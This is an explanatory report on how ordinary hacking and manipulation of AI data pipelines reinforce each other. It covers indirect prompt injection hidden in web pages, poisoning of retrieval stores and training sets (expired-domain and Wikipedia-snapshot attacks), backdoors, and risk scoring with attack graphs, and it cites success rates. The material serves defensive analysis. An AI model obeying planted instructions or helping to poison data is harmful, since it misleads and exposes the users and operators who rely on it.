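# How adversarial inputs and weak AI data pipelines amplify conventional cyberattacks

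## What a machine-learning data pipeline is, and the two kinds of attack on it

A machine-learning model is software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A spam filter learns from old email. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, learns from trillions of words of text. A model's data pipeline is the chain of steps that collects, filters and stores data and feeds it to the model, in training and later in use.

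Attackers can target such a system in two ways. They can break into the software, accounts, networks or hardware around the model, as they would with any other computer system, or they can manipulate what the model reads or learns from without breaking in. Each approach can make the other easier, and following a single document through the pipeline is the easiest way to see where they overlap.

### One document, from web page to tool call

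Suppose a hobbyist runs a small website with a page on setting up a home router and a comment box underneath. The hobbyist, the hosting company and anyone with the hobbyist's password can edit the page, and any visitor can add text through the comment box. The hobbyist could look at the page every day and still miss an addition, because browsers don't display every part of a page. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems and found that about 70% of the ones they confirmed were in parts that browsers don't display, such as metadata and comments in the code.

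A crawler, a program that downloads pages in bulk, then copies the page. The July 2026 crawl by Common Crawl (2026), a nonprofit that gives away its archives, holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.5 million hosts and 33.2 million registered domains. Threat researchers at Google note that the archive includes blogs, forums and comments, though it skips sites that require a login or refuse crawlers. Millions of people can therefore add text to it. The crawler records whatever the server sends, whether or not the site's owner wrote it. A copy made this way falls well short of having *provenance*, a verifiable record of where data, software or a model came from and how it was made.

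Developers discard most of what a crawler collects because it is no use for training. The pipeline behind *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented language model, started with 252.6 billion documents. Rule-based filters cut them to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, or about one in 26 of the original documents. According to *FLUX* (2026), curation pipelines share much the same design, and the undesirable data in a crawl falls into two broad categories, noise and semantically weak content. A well-written page planted on purpose fits neither category, because this screening is for quality.

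The closest thing to a security check at this stage is a blocklist of web addresses. The web filter in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) blocks known malicious domains, and the one in *CuraWeb* (2026) blocks spam and adult sites, which removes about 5.5% of the documents that reach it. Blocklists filter sites by reputation, so the router page passes regardless of who last edited it. The *CuraWeb* pipeline also computes a hash of every document, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character changes. Hashes are a standard tool for detecting tampering, but the pipeline uses them only to find duplicates because it has no trusted original to compare with. Searching the text itself for attacks is also difficult. When Google's researchers searched for planted instructions, most of the hits were harmless pages that discussed the subject.

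The surviving text goes into training, where an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the text well. The engineers can change this stage, and so can anyone who takes over their accounts or tampers with a software library they use. Developers usually then tune the model on smaller sets of questions, answers and ratings. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) points out that these sets may come from many people. Some operators also feed data from daily use back into training, so an ordinary user may end up writing training data too. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) includes this loop in its general diagram of an AI system.

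Developers normally check the result of training by looking at whether the error falls as expected and how the model scores on tests. A behaviour that appears only on rare inputs can pass both checks. Checking the training process is harder because two untampered runs of the same recipe can end with slightly different parameters. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the last digits, and different chips add long sums in different orders. An outsider can't easily tell whether a difference comes from rounding or tampering.

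In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making every type of chip perform operations in the same order. They released a model of 1.61 billion parameters together with its training data and a tool that lets anyone replay a single training step and compare the result bit for bit. They present it as the first language model that outsiders can audit in full, so such audits are hardly normal practice. The audit proves only that the model came from the declared data, so it would still pass if that data contained a planted page.

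Training ends with a *checkpoint*, a saved file of the model's learned parameters. Many organisations download somebody else's checkpoint instead of training a large model themselves. The file's creator could alter it, as could anyone who controls the account that publishes it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) recommends checksums or digital signatures, which can confirm that the file is the one its publisher uploaded. These checks are worth having, but they don't show what the parameters do.

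Now a company uses the model as a help-desk assistant. It connects a *retrieval store*, a database whose passages the software fetches and adds to the model's input when it answers, and an employee saves the router page there. The page was one of billions of documents in the model's training data, but now it appears in the input beside the customer's question. Anyone who can add to the store, or edit a page before the company copies it, can put text into the model's input.

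Then the company gives the model tools, which makes it an *agent*, meaning a model that can take actions such as running commands or sending messages. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) counts both the descriptions of tools and the results they return among the model's inputs, so people who write a tool also write part of the model's input. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) warns that an attacker may be able to plant instructions in such data or tools without the user typing anything.

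Operators can check these last two stages with classifiers that look for planted instructions, or with markers that separate trusted text from untrusted text. Vassilev and colleagues list both methods but don't measure how many operators use them, and they conclude that current measures don't give full protection. In 5,200 tests on 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that smaller models followed instructions in web pages up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, and less often when they also received its structure.

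### The attacks and their names

*Integrity* means that nobody has altered data, a model or its outputs without authorisation. If a thief uses the hobbyist's password to change the router page, the page has lost its integrity, even if the new advice is better.

A *conventional attack* is an attack on software, accounts, networks or hardware that would work whether or not a model was present. Many such attacks go through the *software supply chain*, meaning the packages, build systems, registries and accounts through which software reaches its users. Smith and Ingram describe a case from late 2022, when someone uploaded a malicious package to the public index of Python software under the name of a component of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework. Installers downloaded the malicious package, which sent usernames, network addresses and files to the attacker. This was a conventional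 attack because it did not depend on the victims' use of machine learning.

An *adversarial input* is one crafted to make a model behave in a way its operator did not intend, such as a chat message that bypasses a model's restrictions. *Evasion* means using an adversarial input to make a trained classifier, a model that sorts things into categories, give the wrong answer. In an example from 2013 that Smith and Ingram reproduce, researchers altered a photograph of a school bus with noise too faint for people to notice, and the classifier labelled it an ostrich.

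*Data poisoning* means inserting or altering training or reference data to change a model's behaviour. For example, an attacker might relabel harmless files as malicious in a malware detector's training set so that the detector learns to raise false alarms. A *backdoor* is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In a 2017 experiment, the trigger was a yellow square that made a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Poisoning is a common way to install a backdoor, but an attacker who can edit the model's parameters directly can install one without it.

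*Prompt injection* is text from an untrusted source that a language model treats as instructions. For example, an email might contain a request to forward the user's other mail to a stranger, and an assistant that reads the inbox might comply. This is possible because data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare the weakness to the one behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but language models have no equally clean way to separate them. Gavish does not expect anyone to solve prompt injection permanently.

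Much of this vocabulary comes from AI 100-2, the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, dates from March 2025. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are to make a system unavailable, to violate its integrity, to extract private information or, for generative systems such as chatbots, to get around restrictions on misuse. The taxonomy's "integrity violation" is a little wider than integrity as defined above, since it covers any attack that forces a system to perform wrongly in a way that serves the attacker's goals. It therefore includes evasion, even though evasion changes no stored files.

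Kiribuchi and colleagues complain that the scheme's categories overlap, with model poisoning (tampering with the parameters themselves) appearing under three identifiers. A bigger limitation for studying combined attacks is that Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave traditional cyberattacks to other taxonomies. They do recognise that AI inherits the weaknesses of ordinary software, and they recommend looking at the whole system. But their classification treats "training data control" as a capability the attacker has, and mostly leaves out how the attacker got it.

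### Why learned behaviour is harder to secure

An engineer can fix a fault in an ordinary program by reading the code, finding the faulty rule, changing it and testing the change. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues explain that developers used to write a program's rules, whereas an algorithm now infers a model's rules from data. Developers can change those rules only indirectly, by changing the data or the way they train the model. The model consists of a very large number of parameters, none of which has to mean anything by itself, so there is no faulty line for an engineer to find.

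The data is no easier to inspect. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person reading day and night would need well over 100,000 years to read them all. A large staff with good search tools could sample the data but not read it in full.

Ordinary software also has hidden flaws, and nobody reads the whole of an operating system, but a suspected flaw in software is easier to investigate and fix than one in a model. An expert can usually read the relevant source code and confirm that a patch removes the fault. The dependable way to remove the influence of bad data from a model is to retrain it without that data, from the beginning or from an earlier checkpoint, which is expensive and requires knowing which data was bad. Cheaper approximate methods exist, with weaker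 guarantees. Further training is not a reliable fix either. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived both later tuning by other users and additional safety training.

Researchers are also trying to find backdoors by examining a model's parameters. But Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical method for building provably undetectable backdoors, though they treat its practicality as unproven. Defenders have a fairly standard routine for recovering a tampered program, but not for a tampered model.

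### How the two kinds of attack strengthen each other

*Amplification* is the gain in an attack's reach, concealment or chance of success when an attacker combines the two kinds of attack. Involving a model in an attack does not amplify it unless the model improves at least one of these. The gain can arise in three ways.

**Hacking gives access to data or models.** Sometimes an attacker can get that access without hacking, as with the comment box under the router page, but often it takes a stolen password or a flaw in a server. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of an ordinary code-injection flaw that lets an attacker alter a model's inputs and so reach other users and agents further along. Smith and Ingram argue that cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than the mathematical attacks that fill the research literature, assuming the attacker already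 has access. That is a large assumption, but a conventional attack can provide the access. How much influence the attacker gains depends on which component they reach.

**Manipulated inputs can extend a conventional attack or conceal it.** An email with planted instructions can make an agent send out files that the attacker had no permission to open. Where a security product relies on a classifier, an attacker who can fool the classifier can hide ordinary malware. Researchers have evaded detectors of malware, malicious PDF files and network intrusions. Poisoning research began in computer security, with attacks on automatic signature generation for computer worms in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008.

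**Shared components spread faults.** A fairly small number of large models support a wide range of applications, so a fault in one model can appear in many products whose makers never touched the training data. Data pipelines also share text and preprocessing methods. For part of its web data, the *Olmo 3* pipeline reused text that an earlier project, DCLM, had extracted from Common Crawl, and the *CuraWeb* pipeline follows the preprocessing of DCLM and another dataset, FineWeb. Because of this overlap, a planted page that gets past one team's filters has a fair chance of getting past another's.

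## How access gained by ordinary hacking becomes influence over a model

Breaking into a server at the company that runs the help-desk assistant doesn't by itself give an attacker control over what the assistant tells customers. That control depends on which files and services the attacker can reach from the server, whether they can change them or only read them, and how the model uses the altered material.

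### What an attacker can do to each part of the system

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel propose a way to trace how ordinary hacking leads to influence over a model. With frameworks such as MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, analysts take one attack at a time and check whether each of its steps would work on their product. The Intel method starts from the *assets*, the things worth protecting, and records what each known flaw would let an attacker do to them. Analysts can then compare that one record with the requirements of any number of attacks.

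The eight types of asset are the model's inputs, its outputs, details about those outputs such as confidence scores, datasets (including retrieval stores), the model's parameters, the settings developers choose for the model and its training, the criteria they use to test and monitor it, and the results of those tests. Security engineers traditionally ask whether an attacker can read an asset, change it or block access to it. The Intel method divides reading and changing into four grades each, which, with blocking access, makes nine capabilities.

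| Capability | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Inspect | Read the whole asset |
| Partially inspect | Read part of it |
| Indirectly inspect | Infer its properties from how the system behaves |
| Monitor | See whether and how often the system uses it |
| Make arbitrary changes | Alter any part of it |
| Make limited changes | Alter only a part, or only in ways that nobody will notice |
| Influence | Affect it indirectly, usually through a related asset |
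| Contribute | Add to it without being able to read it |
| Withhold | Block access to it |

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues consider "contribute" unusually common and damaging in AI systems, because prompt injection and some kinds of poisoning need nothing more.

An attacker who controls one asset also gains some control, usually weaker, over the assets that depend on it. For example, someone who can rewrite the training data can influence the model but can't set its parameters individually. Controlling part of an asset likewise gives some control over the whole. An attacker who rewrites a tool's description changes part of the model's input, but this doesn't let them read the customer's question in the same input.

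A backdoor shows how analysts use these grades. The attacker must be able both to contribute to the training data and, later, to make limited changes to an input so that it contains the trigger. Contributing may take no hacking, as with the comment box under the router page. An attacker who breaks into the storage can alter existing examples, but has to keep the changes inconspicuous because staff may look at them. A conventional attack on a software library that modifies examples just before training gives the attacker a stronger capability and better concealment. Developers rarely save or review those modified copies, so the changes don't have to be subtle.

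The point of entry also affects what an attacker can change. A program that checks a dataset only has to read it. If the program never writes the data back, tampering with the program leaves the stored dataset unchanged, but an attacker could still falsify the results of the check and mislead the developers.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply the method to Enterprise RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), a design for a company assistant with a retrieval store. Software extracts text from the company's documents, email, chat and technical databases, converts it into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and saves them in the store. When a user asks a question, the software fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Users must log in, a gateway controls traffic to the services behind it, and filters check the text entering and leaving the model.

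An attacker might be able to read the store of passages that the model retrieves, rewrite it or only add entries to it. Rewriting and adding both let the attacker influence the model's answer, because retrieved passages become part of its input. The analysts' list of flaws includes conventional problems, such as a gateway login that someone could bypass and weak access controls on the database. The analysts judged the store itself well protected and the filters more likely to be the weak point, so they recommended concentrating on the filters.

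This exercise was done on paper and didn't measure success rates. The grades don't indicate them either, since "influence" covers both a model that repeats a planted passage nine times out of ten and one that does so once in a thousand.

### How much a few planted passages can do

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) measured this for retrieval stores, using three public collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million passages. For each collection, they selected 100 questions with short factual answers, picked a wrong answer to each, and added five passages per question to the store. With PaLM 2, then one of Google's main models, the system gave the chosen wrong answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. Before the attack, it had answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly.

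A planted passage works only if the search retrieves it for the target question and the model then gives the attacker's answer. On the smallest collection, passages that matched the question but contained no answer almost always came up in the search, yet they succeeded only 3% of the time. Passages that argued for the wrong answer, without extra text to help the search find them, succeeded 69% of the time. Passages designed to do both succeeded 97% of the time.

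Five planted passages among millions were enough because the software passed only five passages to the model for each question, and the planted ones took nearly all of those places. When Zou and colleagues had it retrieve more than five, genuine passages came in as well and the attack's success rate fell. The size of the store mattered much less. In a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still worked on at least 94% of the questions.

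The attack succeeded less often against an agent that searched in several steps, at rates of 72%, 58% and 52% on the three collections. A simple defence, rewording each question before the search, reduced the original rates to 87%, 93% and 79%.

Those figures are now mostly outdated because many working systems include a *reranker*, a second model that re-sorts the search results before the answering model receives them. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the PoisonedRAG method on the smallest collection with Llama 3 8B, a small open model. It succeeded 72.6% of the time without a reranker and 34.8% with one, even though the reranker had not been trained on examples of attacks.

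The same researchers then designed an attack with rerankers in mind and got back to 72.2%. This attack needed the reranker's parameters, which are often public. A version without them reached 63.0%, so access to the parameters added about nine percentage points. Two purpose-built defences, RobustRAG and TrustRAG, lowered the 72.2% to 69.2% and 48.0%, respectively. They also raised the time to answer 100 questions from about 3 minutes to 25 and 17 minutes, which few operators would accept.

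Other researchers have limited the attacker to one planted text per question, as in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). Under that limit, *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the PoisonedRAG method succeeded only 22% to 46% of the time, depending on the model and the collection, while the paper's own method succeeded 61% to 91% of the time. However, the collections were very small, with fewer than 130 genuine passages in one and about 9,100 in the largest, and each result comes from a single run.

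So someone who can write to a store can often decide the answer to a question they have anticipated, at least on the systems tested. The two 2026 papers used models of about 4 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, so their results don't show how often a current leading model would repeat a planted passage that contradicts what it learned in training.

### Where the write access comes from

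All these experiments begin with the planted text already in the store. Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who can add passages but can't read the store or query the model, which the Intel scheme calls "contribute". *TRIS* (2026) describes this kind of poisoning as a threat that "requires only corpus access", but how hard that access is to get depends on the store. It can be easy to get when the store is a copy of Wikipedia, and Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of its documents. For a private company store, their example of an attacker is an insider. Lu and colleagues say their tests don't cover whether a real deployment would grant such access.

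An outsider can get such access with a stolen password for the document system, through a database that requires no login, or through an SQL injection flaw that lets the attacker add records. Once the company indexes the new text so that the search can find it, the assistant may repeat it to every customer who asks a related question. Planted content can persist across queries and sessions (*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026), so the attacker may need to break in only once.

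Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, look for such combinations systematically. They collected 100 papers on attacks against models and 100 published flaws in AI software, added hardware attacks, and built a framework that searches the collection for chains that would achieve a given goal. It sorts attackers into three levels:

- A *remote attacker* can send queries and add files to the store, but those files don't affect other customers.
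- A *privileged attacker* controls some part of the system, such as the training data, the database's administrator account or the collection of tools that an agent uses.
- A *hardware attacker* can exploit the physical behaviour of chips, memory and connections, for example by measuring timing or flipping stored bits.

A remote attacker who breaches the database's access controls becomes a privileged attacker, and a privileged attacker who gains access to precise timers on the machine can mount hardware attacks.

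One of the chains pairs PoisonedRAG with a flaw in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, that let a remote attacker run database commands through a crafted prompt. The main gain is reach, because a remote attacker's own files can mislead only that attacker's own assistant, while text in a shared database could mislead everyone's. Writing directly to the database may also bypass the people or models that check new entries at some companies.

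However, Banerjee and colleagues report no success rate for this pairing. It would work only if the exposed database is the one the assistant searches and the flaw allows writing as well as reading. PoisonedRAG's 97% success rate is not a substitute, because it doesn't include the break-in.

### Attack graphs for machine learning

Network defenders have long used *attack graphs* to work out where a break-in could lead. These diagrams show the steps an attacker could take, the preconditions for each step, and how completing one step can meet the preconditions for others. MulVAL, an open-source program, draws them automatically from a list of an organisation's computers, their known flaws and the connections its firewalls allow.

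MulVAL did not represent models, so it treated tampering with a training file like tampering with any other file. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, added rules for the parts of a data pipeline and for attacks on models. Their rule for one type of evasion has five preconditions, including the ability to query the model. A comparable rule for poisoning has ten. For example, the attacker must be able to write to the training data and its labels, and the company must eventually retrain the model on that data.

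They demonstrated the extension on a small imaginary company. Its public web server has a flaw that lets outsiders run their own code. Behind a second firewall is a database of training data with an SQL injection flaw. The firewall blocks the internet but accepts connections from the web server, and another machine retrains the model from the database every hour. The program found two ways to make the model give wrong answers:

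- **Evasion alone.** The attacker poses as a customer and sends queries until an altered input fools the model.
- **Hacking and poisoning together.** The attacker takes over the web server, uses its connection to reach the database, changes the training data there and waits for the next retraining.

To score a path, the program multiplies the probabilities of steps that must all succeed. Where several routes lead to the same point, it adds their probabilities and subtracts the overlap. It then multiplies the path's probability by a damage score to get the risk. The evasion path had a probability of 0.6 and a damage score of 0.33, for a risk of about 0.2. The combined path had a probability of 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35, or about 0.15, and a damage score of 0.66, for a risk of about 0.1. By this measure, the combined attack does twice the damage but is only a quarter as likely, so the company should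 deal with evasion first.

The numbers are not very reliable. Bitton and colleagues took 0.71 and 0.61 from a standard severity scale for software flaws, where they rate how complicated a flaw is to exploit, and used them as probabilities. The 0.35 comes from a similar scale for attacks on models. As printed, their formula assigns 0.35 to the best-performing attacks, but their worked example assigns it to a poor one, which makes more sense. If 0.71 replaced the 0.35, the two paths would tie at about 0.2.

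The graph's structure is more reliable than its scores. Bitton and colleagues surveyed eight experts, who rated access to training data as hard to obtain. Poisoning attacks received fairly low severity scores, which the researchers attributed to the need for write access. These ratings are reasonable for an attacker who has only machine-learning methods, but in the imaginary company, two ordinary software flaws provide the access.

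### How likely a whole chain is

The chance that a chain succeeds is the product of its steps' chances, each taken on the condition that the earlier steps have succeeded:

P(chain) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

PoisonedRAG's 97% is the chance of a wrong answer once the attacker's passages are already in the store. The whole attack's chance of success is that figure multiplied by the chance of getting the passages there. If an attacker had, say, a one-in-ten chance of doing so, the whole attack would have a chance of just under 10%.

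To find out whether a combination is worth the trouble, one has to compare it with the alternatives. The *amplification factor* is the chance of success with both methods divided by the better of the chances with either method alone:

amplification factor = P(both) ÷ the larger of P(conventional alone) and P(manipulated data or inputs alone)

All three probabilities must refer to the same goal, the same target and about the same effort. The combination helps if the factor is above 1, while a factor below 1 means the attacker would do better with a single method. If neither method could succeed alone, the factor has no finite value, and it is clearer to say that the attack needs both. The factor leaves out gains in reach and concealment, which could make a combination worthwhile even when the factor is 1.

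Suppose an attacker wants the help-desk assistant to give customers a false support number. **All the numbers in this example are invented.**

| Method | Steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated data alone | An employee saves the attacker's public web page in the store (0.05), the search retrieves it (0.8), the model repeats the number (0.75) | 0.03 |
| Conventional attack alone | The attacker takes over the web server (0.3) and alters replies on their way to customers (0.2) | 0.06 |
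| Both | The attacker takes over the web server (0.3), writes to the store from there (0.5), the search retrieves the text (0.8), the model repeats the number (0.75) | 0.09 |

The amplification factor is 0.09 ÷ 0.06, or 1.5. Comparing the combination with the public web page alone would exaggerate the gain, giving a factor of 3, because an attacker who controls the web server could tamper with the replies directly. The factor also depends heavily on the link between the server and the store. If the store had its own login and the chance of writing to it fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the combination would succeed only 1.8% of the time. The factor would drop to 0.3, and the attacker would have a better chance of success without using the model.

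### When one unpatched system opens several steps

The "given" in the formula is easy to overlook when people test each protection separately and multiply the failure rates. That calculation is right only if an attacker's success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Banerjee and colleagues used it for their demonstration against safety filters, multiplying success rates from separate tests, some of them by other research groups.

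In another invented example, a company protects its retrieval store with a login, a restriction on network connections and an alarm for unusual changes, each of which fails on 10% of days. Multiplying gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so an attacker would get past all three on one day in a thousand.

Now suppose that all three run on the same server and fail only when it lacks a security patch, which happens on 10% of days. Testing each one separately would still show a 10% failure rate, but all three fail on the same days. When the login fails, the other two are certain to fail as well, so the probability that all three fail is 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1. The attacker gets through on one day in ten, a hundred times as often as one would expect from multiplying the three separate failure rates.

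Failures on separate machines can have a common cause. A team that neglects updates on the web server probably neglects them on the database too, and an attacker skilled enough to exploit one flaw has a better than average chance with the next. In such cases, separate failure rates make the whole chain look less likely than it is. They can also make it look more likely than it is, because a clumsy break-in may alert the staff, who then lock the database before the attacker reaches it. Finding out which effect is larger requires testing the whole chain on one system.

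## How tampered web pages get into training sets

An attacker who wants to change a model's training data usually can't log in to the developer's machines and doesn't know which web pages the developer will use. Research on data poisoning mostly skipped this difficulty. Hundreds of papers assumed the attacker could already alter the training set, then measured the damage or tested defences. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to get altered data into a training set without breaking into a computer. An attacker can buy web domains whose owners have let them lapse, or edit Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled copy of the site is made.

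### Buying domains that a dataset still lists

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, each with a caption or a person's name, and developers download the pictures themselves. This saves storage and avoids some copyright and privacy problems, but years can pass between the day a dataset's maintainers collect an address and the day a developer downloads the picture.

If a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can register the name and put new files at the old addresses. Criminals have exploited lapsed domains for years, for example to serve malware through scripts that other sites still load from them. Carlini and colleagues applied the same technique to datasets and called it *split-view poisoning*, because the maintainer and the developer see different content at the same address.

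"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examines ten datasets. The three oldest, PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face, match photographs of faces with names. The other seven match pictures with captions: Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), Conceptual 12M (CC12M), LAION-400M, LAION-2B-en, LAION-2B-multi, LAION-1B-nolang and COYO-700M. In 2022, the researchers looked up every domain in the datasets' image links and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. They concluded that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M.

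Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker with $1,000 could control 0.02% to 0.79% of the data, depending on the dataset. This is probably too high, because their table lists 0.01% to 0.61% for that budget and an earlier version of the paper gave the higher range for $10,000. Even the lower range could be enough, since they note that attacks on uncurated datasets often need only 0.01% of the data.

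Old datasets are the most exposed because more of their domains have expired, but a dataset can be vulnerable on the day it comes out. When COYO-700M was released, 0.15% of its image links pointed to expired domains costing less than $10,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the links, and some of the domains collected early had already expired.

People also still download the old lists. The researchers bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests for six months, answering each one with an error message. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on their domains, and those pictures made up at least half of its requests to the domains. By this strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

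Someone who buys a domain can change the pictures it hosts but not their captions, which are stored in the published list. To test whether this limit would protect a model, Carlini and colleagues altered a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten words, such as "apple", they chose 1,000 entries whose captions contained the word and replaced all 1,000 pictures with the same unrelated picture. The attack succeeded if a model trained on the altered copy labeled that picture with the chosen word. It succeeded for six of the ten words, although each attempt changed only 0.00025% of the dataset's 400 million pictures.

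The researchers found no sign that anyone had actually carried out this attack. They searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In CC3M they found one, whose new owner was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but that search was less thorough because they sampled only a few thousand domains, while about 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains served at least one changed picture.

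### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Developers usually get Wikipedia's text by downloading snapshots, which for the English Wikipedia come out twice a month. Volunteers undo most vandalism on the live site within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time has little chance of reaching a training set. But the software that makes a snapshot goes through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so an attacker can predict roughly when it will reach a particular article. An edit made shortly before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the site ten minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this attack *frontrunning poisoning*.

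A malicious edit fails if it comes after the software has copied the article or if a volunteer undoes it before then. The researchers could usually predict the copying time to within about 30 minutes, and they allowed another 30 minutes for uncertainty about the true copying times, so an attacker would have to act up to an hour early. In 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history, about 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the bad edit. Using cautious assumptions about both kinds of failure, the researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of articles, the figure that Zou and colleagues cite for retrieval stores.

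The researchers made no edits themselves, and they say blocked accounts and limits on editing speed would probably keep an attacker from tampering with 6.5% of the encyclopedia. The figure is better read as the rough chance that one well-timed edit gets into the snapshot. An attacker targeting only a few articles could also repeat the edit after each reversal. Smaller editions are often easier targets because their snapshots take less time and run more predictably. Of the 35 other languages studied, 22 had a higher rate than English, and the highest rate was 25.3%.

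### Hashes, delays and who adopted them

Carlini and colleagues recommend guarding against expired domains by having maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each picture and having download programs discard any file that doesn't match. This reliably catches a swapped picture, provided the original was sound when the maintainers computed the hash, but it also rejects pictures that a site has merely resized or compressed. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, most of them harmless.

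*Perceptual hashes*, which stay nearly the same when a picture changes slightly, would save many of those pictures. But they are much easier to fool, because an attacker can adjust a malicious picture until its hash matches the original's.

Six of the ten datasets adopted cryptographic hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M, LAION-2B-en, LAION-2B-multi and LAION-1B-nolang. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests they logged, but users have to switch it on, which could be a serious weakness. PubFig and FaceScrub already had cryptographic hashes, but only one of the six popular download scripts the researchers examined for each dataset could check them.

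Wikipedia could defend against malicious edits timed to its snapshots by changing the process so that an edit has to survive longer to be included. It could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so an edit made at a random point in the day would have about a 10% chance (2.5 ÷ 24) of still being there when the software copied the page. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Volunteers on the English edition reverse about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism in a snapshot to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be.

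Both changes work only if someone notices the bad edit. An attacker could pick a quiet article or a language with few moderators, or write something that looks legitimate to a human reader. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper doesn't report any change to the snapshot schedule.

*AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and allied agencies, recommends hashes and randomised or delayed snapshots, but says these measures don't work for general web crawls. A crawl has no trusted original to compare with and no editors to review changes, and a legitimate update can change a page completely. The agencies suggest trusting material only if it appears on many different sites, and advise organisations that can't vet crawled data to avoid it for now. Few developers of language models could follow that advice, since crawled pages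 make up most of their training text.

### From a comment box to the training set

One attacker's text is a negligible part of Common Crawl because the crawl is so large, but filtering can greatly increase its share. Carlini and colleagues calculate that one megabyte of planted text would be 2.5 billionths of Common Crawl. If the same megabyte got through the filters for CC-100, a multilingual dataset made from the crawl, it would be 12 millionths of the English portion, almost 5,000 times as large a share. In the much smaller portion for Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia, it would be 9.1%. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether planted text gets through the filters, which Carlini and colleagues did not measure.

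Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured this for public comments, like those under the hobbyist's router page. Their method, called HALFLIFE, treats the journey as a chain of three stages:

P(included) = P(the page takes comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(the filters keep the page)

For the first stage, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced real comments in their copies of the pages with short planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the program that developers of open models use to extract plain text from web pages. The planted text remained 71.9% of the time. Then they applied the filters behind *Olmo 3*'s training data. The rule-based filters kept 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filters kept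 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what remained. Together, the filters kept 5.5% of the pages.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Pages left from 100,000 tried |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | about 2,440 |
| The filters keep the page | 5.5% | about 134 |

The overall rate is about 0.13%, which Graf and colleagues note is larger than Wikipedia's share of the *Olmo 3* data (0.067% of documents). The comparison somewhat overstates what an attacker would likely achieve, since they would have to try every page in the crawl to reach 0.13%.

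The wording of a comment seems to matter less than where the attacker posts it. Pages with their original comments got through the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments. The researchers also had a language model rewrite comments over several rounds of feedback from the filters, but the pages did not get through significantly more often. A likely reason is that the filters accept or reject a whole page, and a comment of a few dozen words is a small part of it.

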